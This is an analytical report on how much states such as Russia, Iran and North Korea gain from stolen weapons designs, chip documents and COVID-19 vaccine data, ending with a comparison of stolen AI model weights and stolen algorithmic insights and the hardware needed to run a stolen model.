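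North Korea's second 5,000-ton destroyer tipped over during its launch in May 2025 while Kim Jong Un watched. State media blamed carelessness. Sliding a ship that size sideways into the water depends on timing, the state of the slipway and workers who have done it before, and a drawing of the finished ship doesn't provide any of these. North Korea refloated and repaired the ship and launched it again within weeks, so the lack of skill caused only a short delay and some embarrassment.

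### The American drone that Iran copied

Iran's copies of the RQ-170, an American stealth reconnaissance drone, are the clearest case of imitation in this section. Iran captured an RQ-170 largely intact in December 2011. It said its forces had taken control of the drone electronically, while American officials said the operators had lost control of it.

In May 2014 Iran displayed what it called a copy of the captured RQ-170, and it later showed other similar drones. The Simorgh is about as large as the original, and the Saegheh is much smaller. In February 2018 an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had entered Israel from Syria, and Israeli officers said its design came from the RQ-170. Iran took about six years to go from capturing the aircraft to using a derivative in operations.

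| Feature | What Iran did with it |
|---|---|
| Tailless flying-wing shape | Reproduced |
| Size | Reproduced in the Simorgh; the Saegheh is much smaller |
| Wheeled landing gear | Left out of some Saegheh models, which take off from a rack and land on skids |
| Engine | Apparently replaced with smaller engines that Iran could obtain |
| Radar-absorbing materials | No public evidence of an equal |
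| Sensors and satellite link | No public evidence of an equal |
| Weapons | Added; the RQ-170 was a reconnaissance aircraft |

Iran mostly reproduced features that engineers can measure with a ruler or a laser scanner. A captured aircraft is a better source for these features than a file, which can be outdated or missing pages. With a file, Iran's engineers would have had to trust the drawing and guess which later changes were missing.

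The specimen probably helped less with the coatings and electronics, for which a complete set of production files would have been more useful. Iran may also have been able to copy some of the coating but decided it wasn't worth the cost for a drone it expected to lose.

The evidence linking the copies to the captured drone is strong, because the shape is distinctive and Iran boasts of the connection. It is less clear how much time the capture saved. Iran had been building drones since its war with Iraq in the 1980s, and it could have tried to design a flying wing from photographs and published aerodynamics. Without the captured drone, it would probably have taken longer to find a shape that flew stably without a tail, and it might not have tried.

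The Shahed-136, the drone that made Iran an important supplier, has no visible features taken from the RQ-170. It is a cheap propeller-driven weapon with a triangular wing, and its engine and electronics are simple enough for Iran to make or buy. Russia has fired it at Ukraine in large numbers since 2022. Iran sold Russia drones and then helped it set up a factory, so Russia did not have to steal the design. Russian production grew quickly because the deal included parts, training and manufacturing methods.

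### Dutch documents and Russian chips

Stolen documents are harder to use in Russia's chip industry, because few products depend as heavily as chips on machines that only a handful of companies can build. The Dutch company ASML is the leading maker of lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns on chips. Chipmakers name each generation of their technology by a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means finer features and usually faster chips.

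In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison for sharing files from ASML and another technology company with a person in Russia, as Euronews (2025) reported. Prosecutors had alleged that he copied hundreds of manuals and technical documents from ASML, the chipmaker NXP and a start-up named Mapper, delivered them in Moscow on USB sticks and received 40,000 euros, according to NL Times' *Dutch prosecutors seek 4-year prison term for Russian ex-ASML worker* (2025). The court convicted him of sending files through Google Drive and Telegram between January 2023 and August 2024, but acquitted him of carrying the USB sticks to Russia.

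The defence seems to have argued that the files were out of date. According to the translation of the ruling in Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025), the judges called this irrelevant because even old files can be very useful to a country that knows much less. They did not mention that a Russian plant with twenty-year-old machines has more use for a manual of that age than for the newest one, which is another reason they may be right. But the judges were assessing how serious the offence was, and their statement is not evidence that a Russian factory used the files.

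The state of Russian chipmaking in late 2026 leaves little room for a large gain so far:

| Generation | First in wide use | Position in Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | Mid-1990s | First production model of a Russian-built lithography machine due to reach a customer in December 2026 |
| 130 nm | About 2001 | Plants use foreign machines; the first Russian-built one is in internal tests |
| 90 nm | About 2004 | The company Mikron makes chips with licensed technology on foreign machines |
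| 65 nm | About 2006 | Official target for mass production is 2028 |
| 28 nm | About 2011 | Planned for five years after a future plant starts up; a state plan had promised it by 2027 |

*Россия запускает литографы в серию* (Dexter, 2026) reports the December delivery. *В России планируют производство 28-нанометровых чипов* (Dexter, 2026) reports plans for a plant that would begin with 55 to 40 nm chips. The 130 nm machine is unlikely to enter volume production before 2029, according to *Russian firm completes country's first 130nm-capable chipmaking tool* (Shilov, 2026).

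The Russian machines do not look like direct copies. The 350 nm model's light source is a solid-state laser, whereas ASML used mercury lamps for that generation, as Tom's Hardware's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool* explains. A Belarusian company with its own history in the field helped develop it. Stolen manuals might have helped with lenses or alignment, but no public evidence shows that they did.

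Russia's experience with licensed chip technology is a better guide to what the documents could be worth. Mikron licensed 90 nm technology from the French-Italian company STMicroelectronics in 2010, so it had the instructions and a seller that wanted the project to succeed. Most of the equipment was ready by the end of 2012, but the first chip reached customers in about 2015 because small production volumes and a shortage of money had slowed the transfer, according to ZeptoBars' *Mikron 1663RU1* (2015). A 2011 agreement for 65 nm chips ended in 2014, when sanctions followed the annexation of Crimea, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Leap into past* (2024). Twelve years later, Russia still does not mass-produce 65 nm chips.

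Money did not solve the problem either. Another Russian chipmaker, Angstrem, guaranteed a loan of 815 million euros for a plant that was to make 110 to 130 nm chips. The project failed, and claims against the company grew to 1.3 billion euros, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Largest Chip Maker Posts 98% Profit Collapse* (2026). Russia has also had designs of its own. Baikal Electronics developed its own processors but dropped one project in November 2025 because it could not get enough silicon chips to assemble the processors, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia fails to lower dependency on tech imports*. If Russian companies can't get their own designs made, stolen designs would not have helped them.

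The files may have been most useful for running machines Russia already had, a benefit the table would not show. Five ASML machines were working in Russia in 2022, according to The Insider, and Russian plants have since smuggled in more old ones. ASML can't legally service them. The Insider's *Dutch court jails Russian engineer for 3 years over tech espionage* reports that the convicted engineer passed on information about how to configure production lines. For a technician who has the machine but can't call its maker, a manual could reduce lost production from a year to a week. The benefit would appear as more working chips from each wafer, but those figures are secret.

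Even such a gain would be hard to credit to the theft alone, because staff at Mapper's Moscow plant had legally learned part of the technology years before the files arrived. A Russian state company had helped finance Mapper, and the plant kept making lithography components after the Dutch parent went bankrupt in 2018, according to Computable's *ASML opnieuw dupe van bedrijfsspionage* (2024).

### Learning an enemy's weaknesses

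In its account of the Daewoo break-in, FDD also suggested that North Korean planners might search the documents for weaknesses in South Korean submarines. North Korea seems more likely to benefit this way than by copying a submarine. An enemy can use information about how deep a hull can survive, what noise a propeller makes and where a sonar has blind spots, and the owner can't change these without rebuilding the vessel.

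Stolen war plans take even less work to use. In 2017 a South Korean lawmaker said that North Korean hackers had taken 235 gigabytes from a military network the year before, including plans to kill the North Korean leadership in a war. Officers in Pyongyang could read such a plan and, the same day, change where Kim sleeps or which roads his convoy takes. But a plan loses its value quickly once its owner discovers the theft, because rewriting it takes far less work than redesigning a submarine.

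The plans for the laser weapon could be similarly useful, even though North Korea might take decades to build a comparable laser. A drone unit that knows the weapon's range and how long it takes to burn through a wing can plan its routes and decide how many drones to send. A bill of materials can also show a smuggler which parts to order and who makes them.

These uses still require some technical ability. Someone has to understand a sonar specification to find the gap in it, and a navy that knows how a submarine sounds needs hydrophones good enough to hear it. North Korea's old patrol boats might gain little from a perfect recording of a South Korean vessel's propeller. A minefield would need only a sensor tuned to the right noise, which is much easier to build than a submarine.

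## COVID-19 vaccines in Russia, Iran and North Korea after the hacking of 2020

The vaccine programs of 2020 and 2021 left a fuller public record than the weapons programs did. Developers published trial results, and foreign buyers complained about late doses. This makes it possible to compare the dates of the hacking with the dates when the three countries designed, tested and made their vaccines.

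On 16 July 2020 Britain, Canada and the United States accused APT29, a hacking group that they considered part of Russian intelligence, of targeting vaccine developers in all three countries. The *Advisory* (2020) from the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, stated that the group had done so "throughout 2020" and very probably wanted information on how companies were developing and testing their vaccines. American officials thought the hackers meant to speed up Russia's own vaccine, not to sabotage anyone else's, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets*. The summary adds that officials suggested the attacks had not been hugely successful. Chemistry World reported that a spokesman for President Vladimir Putin denied that Russia was involved.

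### Could stolen data have reached Sputnik V in time?

Russia's main vaccine, Sputnik V, came from the Gamaleya Institute, a state research centre in Moscow. The Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF), a state fund, paid for the work and sold the vaccine abroad. Gamaleya was already working on a prototype when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March 2020, according to Baraniuk's *Covid-19*, a review for the medical journal BMJ.

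| 2020 | Sputnik V | Western vaccines and the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| January–February | Work begins, on an unknown date | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence; Oxford University announces vaccine research |
| March | Gamaleya is working on a prototype | Russian hackers reportedly try to break into Oxford's network |
| April–May | Gamaleya staff receive the first doses during the spring | Oxford begins human trials |
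| June–July | The first official trials begin | Oxford publishes its first results; the three governments disclose the hacking |
| August | Russia registers the vaccine on 11 August | AstraZeneca, Oxford's commercial partner, is still running its large trials |

Gamaleya had a prototype so early because it already had most of the components. Sputnik V uses two adenoviruses, a type of virus that causes colds, to carry a coronavirus gene into the body's cells. The cells then make the spike protein found on the coronavirus's surface, and the immune system learns to recognise it. *Safety and immunogenicity of an rAd26 and rAd5 vector-based heterologous prime-boost COVID-19* (Logunov, Dolzhikova and colleagues, 2020) reports that Gamaleya's scientists had used the same two adenoviruses in an experimental vaccine against MERS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus. They used results from the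 MERS trial to calculate how many volunteers they needed for the Sputnik V trial. An earlier Russian vaccine against Ebola, licensed in 2015, had also combined two different carrier viruses.

Adapting a MERS vaccine to COVID-19 mainly meant replacing one gene with another. The new gene's sequence was public, and most developers had chosen the spike protein as their target. Hackers who got into Oxford's network in March could therefore have told Gamaleya little new about the basic design.

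Stolen data could have helped with smaller decisions. Gamaleya chose its dose from animal studies that it did not publish, so outsiders can't tell whether foreign data influenced the choice. Early results from Oxford's animals or volunteers might also have reassured the Russians that this type of vaccine worked against the new virus. But Oxford published its first human results on 20 July, so a thief would have had at most a few months' lead over anyone who read the journals.

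Stolen data could not replace tests of Sputnik V itself. Logunov and colleagues gave it to 76 volunteers, enrolled between 18 June and 3 August. Russia registered the vaccine eight days after enrolment ended, before the large final trial began. Baraniuk reports that this trial, with nearly 22,000 participants, later found the vaccine 91.6 percent effective. Russia was the first to register a COVID-19 vaccine mainly because its government was willing to do so before the final trial. Stolen results might have made early registration look safer, but they did not shorten any of Russia's tests.

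Russia's other two early vaccines also show little sign of copying. One used synthetic fragments of viral protein, and the other used whole inactivated virus, a much older method. None of the three Russian vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), as the most novel Western vaccines, from Pfizer and Moderna, did.

### The AstraZeneca blueprint

In October 2021 the British tabloid The Sun made a more specific accusation, reporting that the security services had told ministers that a Russian agent had stolen the "blueprint" of the AstraZeneca vaccine in person and that Russia had used it to create Sputnik V. Gizmodo pointed out that the report relied on unnamed officials and gave almost no details of the theft. A Home Office minister would not confirm the accusation, according to The Independent's *Russian spy ‘stole Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine blueprint and used it to develop Sputnik’*.

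The Gamaleya institute was already working on its prototype vaccine in early March 2020. This is the most important detail missing from Zee News' *Russia stole blueprint for Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine to make Sputnik V, allege sources*, and it makes the article's timeline look less suspicious. In that timeline, hackers attacked Oxford in March, Oxford began its trial in April and Russia announced a vaccine in May.

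RDIF called the story a "blatant lie" and replied that the two vaccines use different platforms, as Meyer (2021), in *Russia furiously denies stealing AstraZeneca ‘blueprint’ to make Sputnik V COVID-19 vaccine*, reports. The difference is real, although both vaccines belong to the same general type:

| Feature | AstraZeneca | Sputnik V |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier in the first dose | Chimpanzee adenovirus | Human adenovirus 26 |
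| Carrier in the second dose | The same chimpanzee adenovirus | Human adenovirus 5 |
| Earlier work by the developer | Oxford's chimpanzee adenovirus vaccines | Gamaleya's MERS and Ebola vaccines |

Gamaleya changed carriers between doses because people can develop immunity to the first carrier, and that immunity might destroy a second dose of the same kind before it takes effect. Gamaleya could not have copied this central feature of Sputnik V from AstraZeneca.

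Another British newspaper, the Daily Express, repeated the claim and then corrected it. Russian state media claimed that the paper had admitted the theft never happened. The Insider's *Russian media claim British newspaper has denied Russian spies swiped AstraZeneca's blueprints* showed that the correction withdrew only the statement that Russia had copied the vaccine, and that the newspaper repeated the allegation of theft the same day. The Insider also noted that Gamaleya's earlier work, which RDIF cited in its defence, explains where the carriers came from but doesn't rule out that stolen files helped adapt them to the new virus.

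This is possible but would probably have saved little time, since the adaptation was the easy part. AstraZeneca's files would have been more useful for manufacturing, because both companies had to grow adenoviruses in very large quantities. But Russia also had a legal way to get that information. In July 2020 the Moscow drugmaker R-Pharm agreed with AstraZeneca to produce the British vaccine in Russia, and that December AstraZeneca announced a trial combining its vaccine with Sputnik V. Stealing the files would only have given Russia the same information sooner.

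### Why Russian factories struggled with a Russian vaccine

Russia's own manufacturers had great difficulty making the vaccine even with its inventor's help. This is useful evidence about tacit knowledge, because they had nearly everything a thief would want, and in most cases more.

To make Sputnik V, a factory grows human cells in a bioreactor, a vessel that keeps them at the right temperature and acidity. Technicians infect the cells with the modified adenovirus, let it multiply and separate it from the cell remains. Small changes in the conditions can ruin a batch. Ilya Yasny, a Russian biotechnology investor, told the New Yorker that human cells "can be very capricious" and that every bioreactor "comes with its own surprises" (Walt and Meyer, 2021, *Even as nearly 60 countries sign on, big questions still hang over*).

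| Date | Plan or promise | What factories had made |
|---|---|---|
| Early November 2020 | More than 10 million doses a month | About 70,000 doses a week |
| Early December 2020 | 2 million doses within days, according to Putin | About 500,000 complete two-dose sets |
| Late March 2021 | 10 million doses a month from R-Pharm alone | Fewer than 1 million doses from R-Pharm |
| 12 May 2021 | Enough for 800 million people during 2021, according to RDIF | 33 million two-dose courses in Russia |

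Output in November was about 3 percent of the planned rate, according to *Russian vaccines*, an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. That month an executive at one of the manufacturers said that nobody could yet stabilise the vaccine, meaning make every batch the same, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Not on Track for Mass Coronavirus Vaccination by Year-End* (2020). Batches often failed Gamaleya's quality tests, and processes that worked in small bioreactors usually failed in larger ones. RDIF insisted that the bioreactors were working well.

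R-Pharm's experience shows why such problems take so long to solve. Its new plant near Moscow had more than 200 bioreactors, according to the Reuters journalists Nikolskaya and Ivanova. The chief executive, Alexei Repik, told them that his staff had learned the process from scratch and had at first run the bioreactors as if "blindfolded". Each batch took at least six weeks. The company then compared it with a reference sample from the developer and poured it away if the two did not match.

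If technicians learn only at the end of a six-week batch that something went wrong, they can make about eight successive attempts in a year. With 200 bioreactors they can try several settings at once, but they still have to wait six weeks for the results. Better instructions would reduce the number of failures but would not make the cells grow faster.

Besides lacking skill, Russia had to compete with the rest of the world for equipment and ingredients, and Putin admitted that the country was short of equipment. OSW adds that Russian drug companies had mostly made generic medicines, so they had little spare capacity for modern biological products and had to build new production lines. Preparations for mass production began only at the end of August 2020, after Western companies had started theirs.

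The difference in supply between the two doses helps to separate these causes. In December 2020 an executive at one manufacturer said that companies had several million first doses in stock but not enough second doses, according to Meduza's *That booster shot is a doozy*. The same inventor developed both doses, and the same companies made them in the same overheated market. A general shortage of equipment should have affected both, so it can't by itself explain why only the second was scarce. The second adenovirus seems to have been harder to grow, and the companies had not yet learned to grow it reliably.

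Having two different doses also made the shortage of skilled people worse, because each dose needed its own production area and team. Vikram Punia, who ran the drugmaker Pharmasyntez, told Nikolskaya and Ivanova that a company can buy equipment and build plants, but competent people matter most in biotechnology and are scarce. His company planned to make only the first dose. In May 2021 RDIF began selling this dose alone as "Sputnik Light". Stronski (2021), in *What Went Wrong With Russia’s Sputnik V Vaccine Rollout?*, treats this as an admission that RDIF had a production problem.

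The Russian companies took longer than they had promised, but no longer than is usual in the industry. Anton Gopka, a biotechnology investor, said mass production on this scale usually takes a year to set up. Nine months after registration, Russia had made 66 million doses. For a country with trained biologists and enough money, the missing skill meant months of delay and many wasted batches.

### Helping foreign factories make it

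RDIF offered Sputnik V to almost any foreign company that could produce it. By July 2021 it had shared its technology and know-how with some 27 manufacturers, according to *Russia Pushes Ahead with Open License Approach to Sputnik V* (Lustig Vijay, 2021). Several Indian manufacturers worked from a common technical file and helped one another improve their yields. India has one of the world's largest vaccine industries, so these manufacturers were about as well prepared as any recipient could be.

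Even Indian manufacturers had trouble with the second dose of Sputnik V. India Today's *Sputnik V hits production roadblock for second dose of Covid vaccine* cites Indian government sources who said that a team of Russian scientists had spent more than a month in India trying to solve the problem. RDIF denied that there were delays. In a statement reported in Telangana Today's *Sputnik V production in India to go fully on stream in September* (2021), it said that several Indian partners had already produced batches of the second dose and that Gamaleya was checking them in Russia. But it also said that the transfer of technology was still under way, with Russian and Indian specialists in active contact. An executive at Dr Reddy's, RDIF's Indian distributor, told reporters that local manufacturers were still absorbing the technology and increasing production, according to Money9.

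Imports could not fill the gap. Dr Reddy's had received about 3 million first doses from Russia by June 2021, but only about 360,000 second doses by early July, Gulf Times reported. Later that year Panacea Biotec, one of the Indian manufacturers, delivered its first batch of the second dose, according to BioSpectrum India. So the transfer worked, but it took months of personal help.

Western companies had similar trouble when they asked other factories to make their vaccines. Caroline Casey, an analyst at the research company Airfinity, told Walt and Meyer that some of these sites performed very well and others fell behind schedule. Gian Gandhi of UNICEF said the difficulty was knowing how to produce a vaccine, not who owned the patents. Stéphane Bancel, the head of Moderna, made the same argument, but he had an interest in it because poorer countries were asking for his company's patents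 to be suspended. Gandhi had no such interest, and the experience in Russia and India supports his view.

A hacker would have been in a much worse position than the Indian companies. The hacker might have obtained the written process and perhaps the test methods, but the companies also received samples to compare their product with and visits from people who had made the vaccine before, and a laboratory in Moscow checked their batches. A hacker who could not send a doubtful batch to the inventor might not know that it had failed.

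Quality control caused problems in Russia too. In June 2021 WHO inspectors raised six concerns about a plant in Ufa that put the vaccine into vials, including the risk of contamination and the reliability of its test data. The plant said it had dealt with them within 48 hours. Slovakia's regulator had complained earlier that the doses it received differed from those described in the published trial, but RDIF angrily denied this. Foreign regulators would have had the same doubts about a vaccine made from a stolen recipe, and the thief would have had more trouble answering them.

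### North Korea

North Korea had far less to work with than Russia or India. It announced in July 2020 that it would try to develop a vaccine. A South Korean lawmaker said North Korean hackers had stolen Pfizer's technology, but it is unclear when. Microsoft said most of the attacks on vaccine makers that it disclosed in November 2020 had failed, according to ABC 17 News' *North Korean hackers stole Covid-19 data from Pfizer, South Korean lawmaker says*.

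The only detailed account of what happened to the data is *North Korea begins human testing of its own COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), from Daily NK, a Seoul news service that relies on informants inside North Korea. An unnamed source told Daily NK in January 2021 that the country had set up a new hacking unit, Bureau 325, to steal vaccine technology, and that researchers at Kim Il Sung University were using what it stole. The source said the researchers had obtained enough know-how but lacked the capacity to produce a vaccine, and that they had to report some kind of progress because Kim Jong Un had ordered one.

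This account fits the idea of absorptive capacity almost too well, and it rests on one person whom nobody can question. Its timeline is also hard to believe. The source said that two stages of human trials were complete and a third was under way, although the main wave of hacking had begun only in October. A real vaccine program could hardly have understood the files, made a product and completed two stages of trials in under four months. Either North Korea had started work on its vaccine before the thefts, or these were not trials in the usual sense. The source's remark that the researchers needed something to show Kim suggests the latter.

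Other evidence supports the claim that North Korea could not have produced a vaccine like Pfizer's. Its first vaccine plant opened in 1946 and its plants once made ten kinds of vaccine, but their capacity declined in the economic crisis of the 1990s. The country now gets most of its vaccines through UNICEF, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Vaccination Capabilities*. Kee Park of Harvard Medical School, who has worked with North Korean doctors, told CNN that he had seen them present gene-splicing techniques. He thought they would fail at the later steps, because the country had too few known infections for a trial and could not easily pay for one abroad. He would have been very surprised if it could make an mRNA vaccine, which many rich countries found difficult.

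North Korea is very good at vaccinating people, however. In 2007 it vaccinated 16 million people against measles in two rounds totaling eight days. 38 North judged that the country could have distributed AstraZeneca's vaccine nationwide with few changes to its refrigerators and trucks, and Pfizer's in a limited area such as Pyongyang. Because North Korea could distribute a finished vaccine but lacked the ability to make one, 25 million donated doses would have helped public health far more than all of Pfizer's files.

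Yet North Korea's government refused AstraZeneca doses from COVAX, the international program that supplied poorer countries, and said that doses offered from China should go to places in greater need. When it reported its first cases on 12 May 2022, North Korea and Eritrea were the only countries without a vaccination program, according to the Wilson Center's *What Can the Korean War Teach Us About Bringing COVID-19 Vaccines to*.

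The lack of a program is therefore weaker evidence about the theft than it looks, because a government that turned down free vaccines may not have tried very hard to make its own. But the refusal also makes it unlikely that North Korea had a working vaccine. The government said that it had no cases and needed no help, and its own vaccine would have let it protect people without foreign help. It would presumably have used such a vaccine, or at least boasted about it.

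### Iran

Iran was better prepared to make vaccines than North Korea. It had two institutes that had produced them for about a century, along with several modern biotechnology companies. It also had a strong reason to make its own, because in January 2021 its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, banned imports of American and British vaccines. Its main COVID-19 vaccines were:

| Vaccine | Method | Producer and foreign partner |
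|---|---|---|
| COVIran Barekat | Whole inactivated virus | Shifa Pharmed, part of a conglomerate under Khamenei's control; no foreign partner |
| FakhraVac | Whole inactivated virus | A research organisation of the defence ministry; no foreign partner |
| Razi Cov Pars | Laboratory-made spike protein | Razi Institute; no foreign partner |
| SpikoGen | Laboratory-made spike protein | CinnaGen, with the Australian company Vaxine |
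| PastoCovac | Part of the spike protein attached to a tetanus protein | Pasteur Institute of Iran, with Cuba's Finlay Institute |
| Sputnik V | Two human adenoviruses | An Iranian company under a Russian licence |

No public evidence links any of these vaccines to stolen data, and most have an obvious legal or local origin. To make an inactivated vaccine, technicians grow the virus, kill it with a chemical and purify what remains. The method is decades old, and Iranian laboratories could get the virus from their own patients. Files from Pfizer or Moderna would have been of little use for this method. The Cuban and Australian vaccines and Sputnik V came with partners who wanted the projects to succeed. Iran had begun to produce Sputnik V by July 2021, according to Lustig Vijay.

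In May 2020 Reuters reported that hackers linked to Iran had tried to break into the email accounts of staff at Gilead, an American company whose antiviral drug remdesivir was then one of the most promising COVID-19 treatments. Gilead did not make a COVID-19 vaccine, so even a successful theft would not explain how Iran developed one.

Iran's difficulties also resembled Russia's. The producer of Barekat promised tens of millions of doses by September 2021 and delivered far fewer. Most of the doses that Iranians received that year came from the Chinese company Sinopharm. If Iran had stolen production methods, they did not eliminate this shortage, and the public record is too limited to show whether they kept it from being worse.

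### What a missing trace can prove

There is no public evidence that stolen data helped in any of the three cases. How strongly this suggests that the data didn't help depends on how likely a real benefit would have been to leave visible traces.

Suppose, for illustration, that the initial probability that a theft helped is 50 percent. Finding no trace of help lowers that probability to about 9 percent if help would leave a trace 90 percent of the time, but only to about 47 percent if it would do so 10 percent of the time.

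Independent scientists can examine a vaccine's ingredients, so they would easily have spotted a chimpanzee adenovirus in Sputnik V. It has none, and Gamaleya's older publications show where the vaccine's carrier viruses came from. This is good evidence that theft contributed little or nothing to the basic design.

Help with a dose, an animal study or a purification step belongs near the second. It might have saved a laboratory two weeks, and nobody outside would have noticed. Russia's production figures show only that any help was not enough to meet the targets. Measuring that help would require knowing what the same factories would have produced without stolen files, and no such figure exists.

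North Korea would have found it hard to hide a successful national vaccine, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the theft did not produce one. But the country's scientists may have learned some molecular biology from the stolen files, and outsiders would not know until the scientists used it for something else.

### Other uses for the data

The thieves may have gained in ways that do not require a factory. For example, a government can use stolen trial results to decide which vaccine to buy or how long to wait for a better one. Some analysts cited by the Wilson Center thought North Korea turned down AstraZeneca's vaccine because it feared side effects. Confidential safety data could have informed such a decision, though published reports of rare blood clots would have been enough to prompt it.

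Russia had another use for its rivals' schedules. Michlin-Shapir and Khvostunova (2021) argue in *The Rise and Fall of Sputnik V* that the Kremlin saw the vaccine as a way to gain influence abroad and put promoting it there ahead of vaccinating Russians. A government that wanted above all to be first would have wanted to know when Oxford or Pfizer expected to finish. Russian officials could have used that information within a day and without scientific expertise, but it is not known whether they had it or acted on it.

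North Korea could also have sold the data. A buyer with its own vaccine plants could have done more with Pfizer's files than North Korea could, but it would have needed the same help that the Indian manufacturers received. The price would have fallen quickly as companies published their results and began licensing their vaccines. No such sale is publicly known.

Among the uses of stolen research, propaganda has the clearest example. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency, which approves drugs for the European Union, disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems and read documents about Pfizer's vaccine. Some of these appeared online in January 2021. The agency said someone had altered part of the correspondence in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. It did not publicly name a culprit. This use of the documents required only some editing and a few internal emails in which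 officials had expressed doubts.

Campaigns of this kind can harm the country that runs them. Michlin-Shapir and Khvostunova found that Russian state media spread frightening stories about the side effects of Western vaccines, and they argue that this made Russians more suspicious of vaccination in general. By late September 2021 Russia had five vaccines of its own, counting Sputnik Light, but only about 28 percent of its people were fully vaccinated.

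## Stolen model weights compared with stolen AI research

A factory that made Sputnik V had to grow every batch, and any batch could fail. Model weights don't have this problem, because a copied file is identical to the original. Anyone who can run the file benefits from the skill the developer's engineers put into training the model, without having to learn it.

Unlike stolen model weights, a stolen insight cannot be run as a model. But in their RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable, in certain respects, than any single model, because a laboratory with the computing power, data and engineers to use an insight can apply it to successive generations of models.

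One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A state that had stolen the method before researchers published it would not have gained a model to use, but it could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more useful.

This comparison rests on argument rather than observed thefts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to measure what stealing a particular insight would be worth. They consulted twenty experts in 2025, mainly about how thieves might obtain insights and how well various protections would work. The experts did not rate what a thief could do with the insights once stolen.

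### What a thief needs to run a model

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* names only two things that someone who has the weights still needs: computing power for inference and the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its calculations. In practice, a thief also needs software, electricity and people to operate the system.

An engineer can work out much of a model's architecture from its weight file. According to answers on an internet forum to the question *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, such a file contains at least a list of blocks of numbers with their sizes, and often a descriptive name for each block. The file may not show which simple formula the model applies between blocks, but there are only a few standard ones, so the engineer can try each.

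An unusual architecture would be harder to reconstruct. One person on the forum guessed that it could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, a range too wide to be much use. More helpfully, the same person said that getting Google's Gemma model to run properly took a fair amount of work, even with a faulty version of the program and a paper describing the model.

A thief would probably have more to work with than the weights. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because an engineer can remember it and many more employees need to know it. Some forum users also thought that someone able to steal the weights could very likely steal part of the code. A missing architecture would therefore be more likely to delay a competent team than to stop it.

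Serving software converts text into numbers for the model, divides the calculations among the chips and handles requests from many users at once. Free programs do this for common architectures. Programmers would have to write the missing parts for a new architecture, which is skilled but ordinary work.

The operators need to keep the servers running and recognise when something is wrong, but they do not need to know how to train a large model, which is a much rarer skill. They can check their work quickly by giving the model published test questions and comparing its score with the developer's. By contrast, the Indian companies that made Sputnik V had to send batches to Moscow to find out whether they had succeeded. An unreleased model has no published scores, so its thief would find it harder to notice a small fault.

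### How much memory the weights take up

A model's parameters are the individual numbers that make up its weights. Accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, work fastest when all the parameters fit in their own memory. The minimum is easy to calculate:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bytes per parameter

A model with one trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in four bits, or half a byte. It therefore fits on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte accelerators, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total.

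| Bits per parameter | Memory for one trillion parameters | 80-gigabyte chips | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 gigabytes | 25 | 4 |
| 8 | 1,000 gigabytes | 13 | 2 |
| 4 | 500 gigabytes | 7 | 1 |

Storing each parameter in fewer bits means rounding it, which usually makes the model slightly worse. A thief with only one server might accept that. Splitting the model across several servers would also require fast connections between them, and more could go wrong.

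These figures leave out working memory. While a model works on a task, it keeps intermediate results for every token, or piece of a word, that it has read or written. Suppose these take up 100 kilobytes per token and a long task involves 100,000 tokens, so that each task needs 10 gigabytes. The server has 140 gigabytes left after loading the weights, so it can handle at most 14 such tasks at once. All 14 use the same copy of the weights, so a second task needs far less extra memory than the first.

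### One copy, thousands of agents and a training run

An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, such as writing and testing a program. On the same assumptions, a state would need about 360 eight-chip servers, or nearly 2,900 chips, to run 5,000 agents at once. Each server uses roughly 6 to 10 kilowatts, so together they would need two to four megawatts of electricity, not counting cooling. The real number of servers could be several times higher or lower, depending on the model, the length of the tasks and how fast the answers have to come.

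Training a model takes much more computing power than running one. RAND estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took thousands of chip-years. If a model takes 4,000 chip-years to train, one eight-chip server would need 500 years. To finish in three months, a developer would need 16,000 chips, or 2,000 servers.

| Task | Eight-chip servers needed |
|---|---|
| Run one copy of a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits | 1 |
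| Run 5,000 agents on long tasks | About 360 |
| Train a model that takes 4,000 chip-years, in three months | 2,000 |

Weights are therefore most useful to a thief who can afford the hardware in the first row of this table but not the last. A government that wants a model to advise a few dozen specialists needs only one or a few servers. If it wants AI to do a noticeable share of the country's programming or research, it needs a data centre, which stealing the weights does not provide.

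RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens. But the estimate is old, and a state under sanctions would probably pay more than a large American company, since it may have to buy its chips from smugglers. An agent that works all day also uses far more tokens than a person who asks a few questions.

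### What the developer still has

A thief with only the weights doesn't have the training recipe, the training data or the records of failed experiments. Banerjee writes in a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, that the weights reveal the architecture but not much else about how the developer made the model. But if the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, Banerjee adds, the thief might be able to learn some trade secrets by questioning it. A reader of the post doubted that current models' training data include such secrets.

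Without the recipe, the thief can adapt the model to particular tasks but cannot easily build its successor. The stolen model works as well as it did on the day of the theft, but it falls further behind every few months as the developer moves on to better ones.

The thief may also lack the programs that surround the model and let it search documents, run calculations, use other software and check its own answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count such techniques as algorithmic insights because they can considerably improve what a model does without changing its weights. Without them, the thief could get worse results than a customer who pays the developer for the same model. But many of these techniques are public, and a good programming team could build a reasonable substitute.

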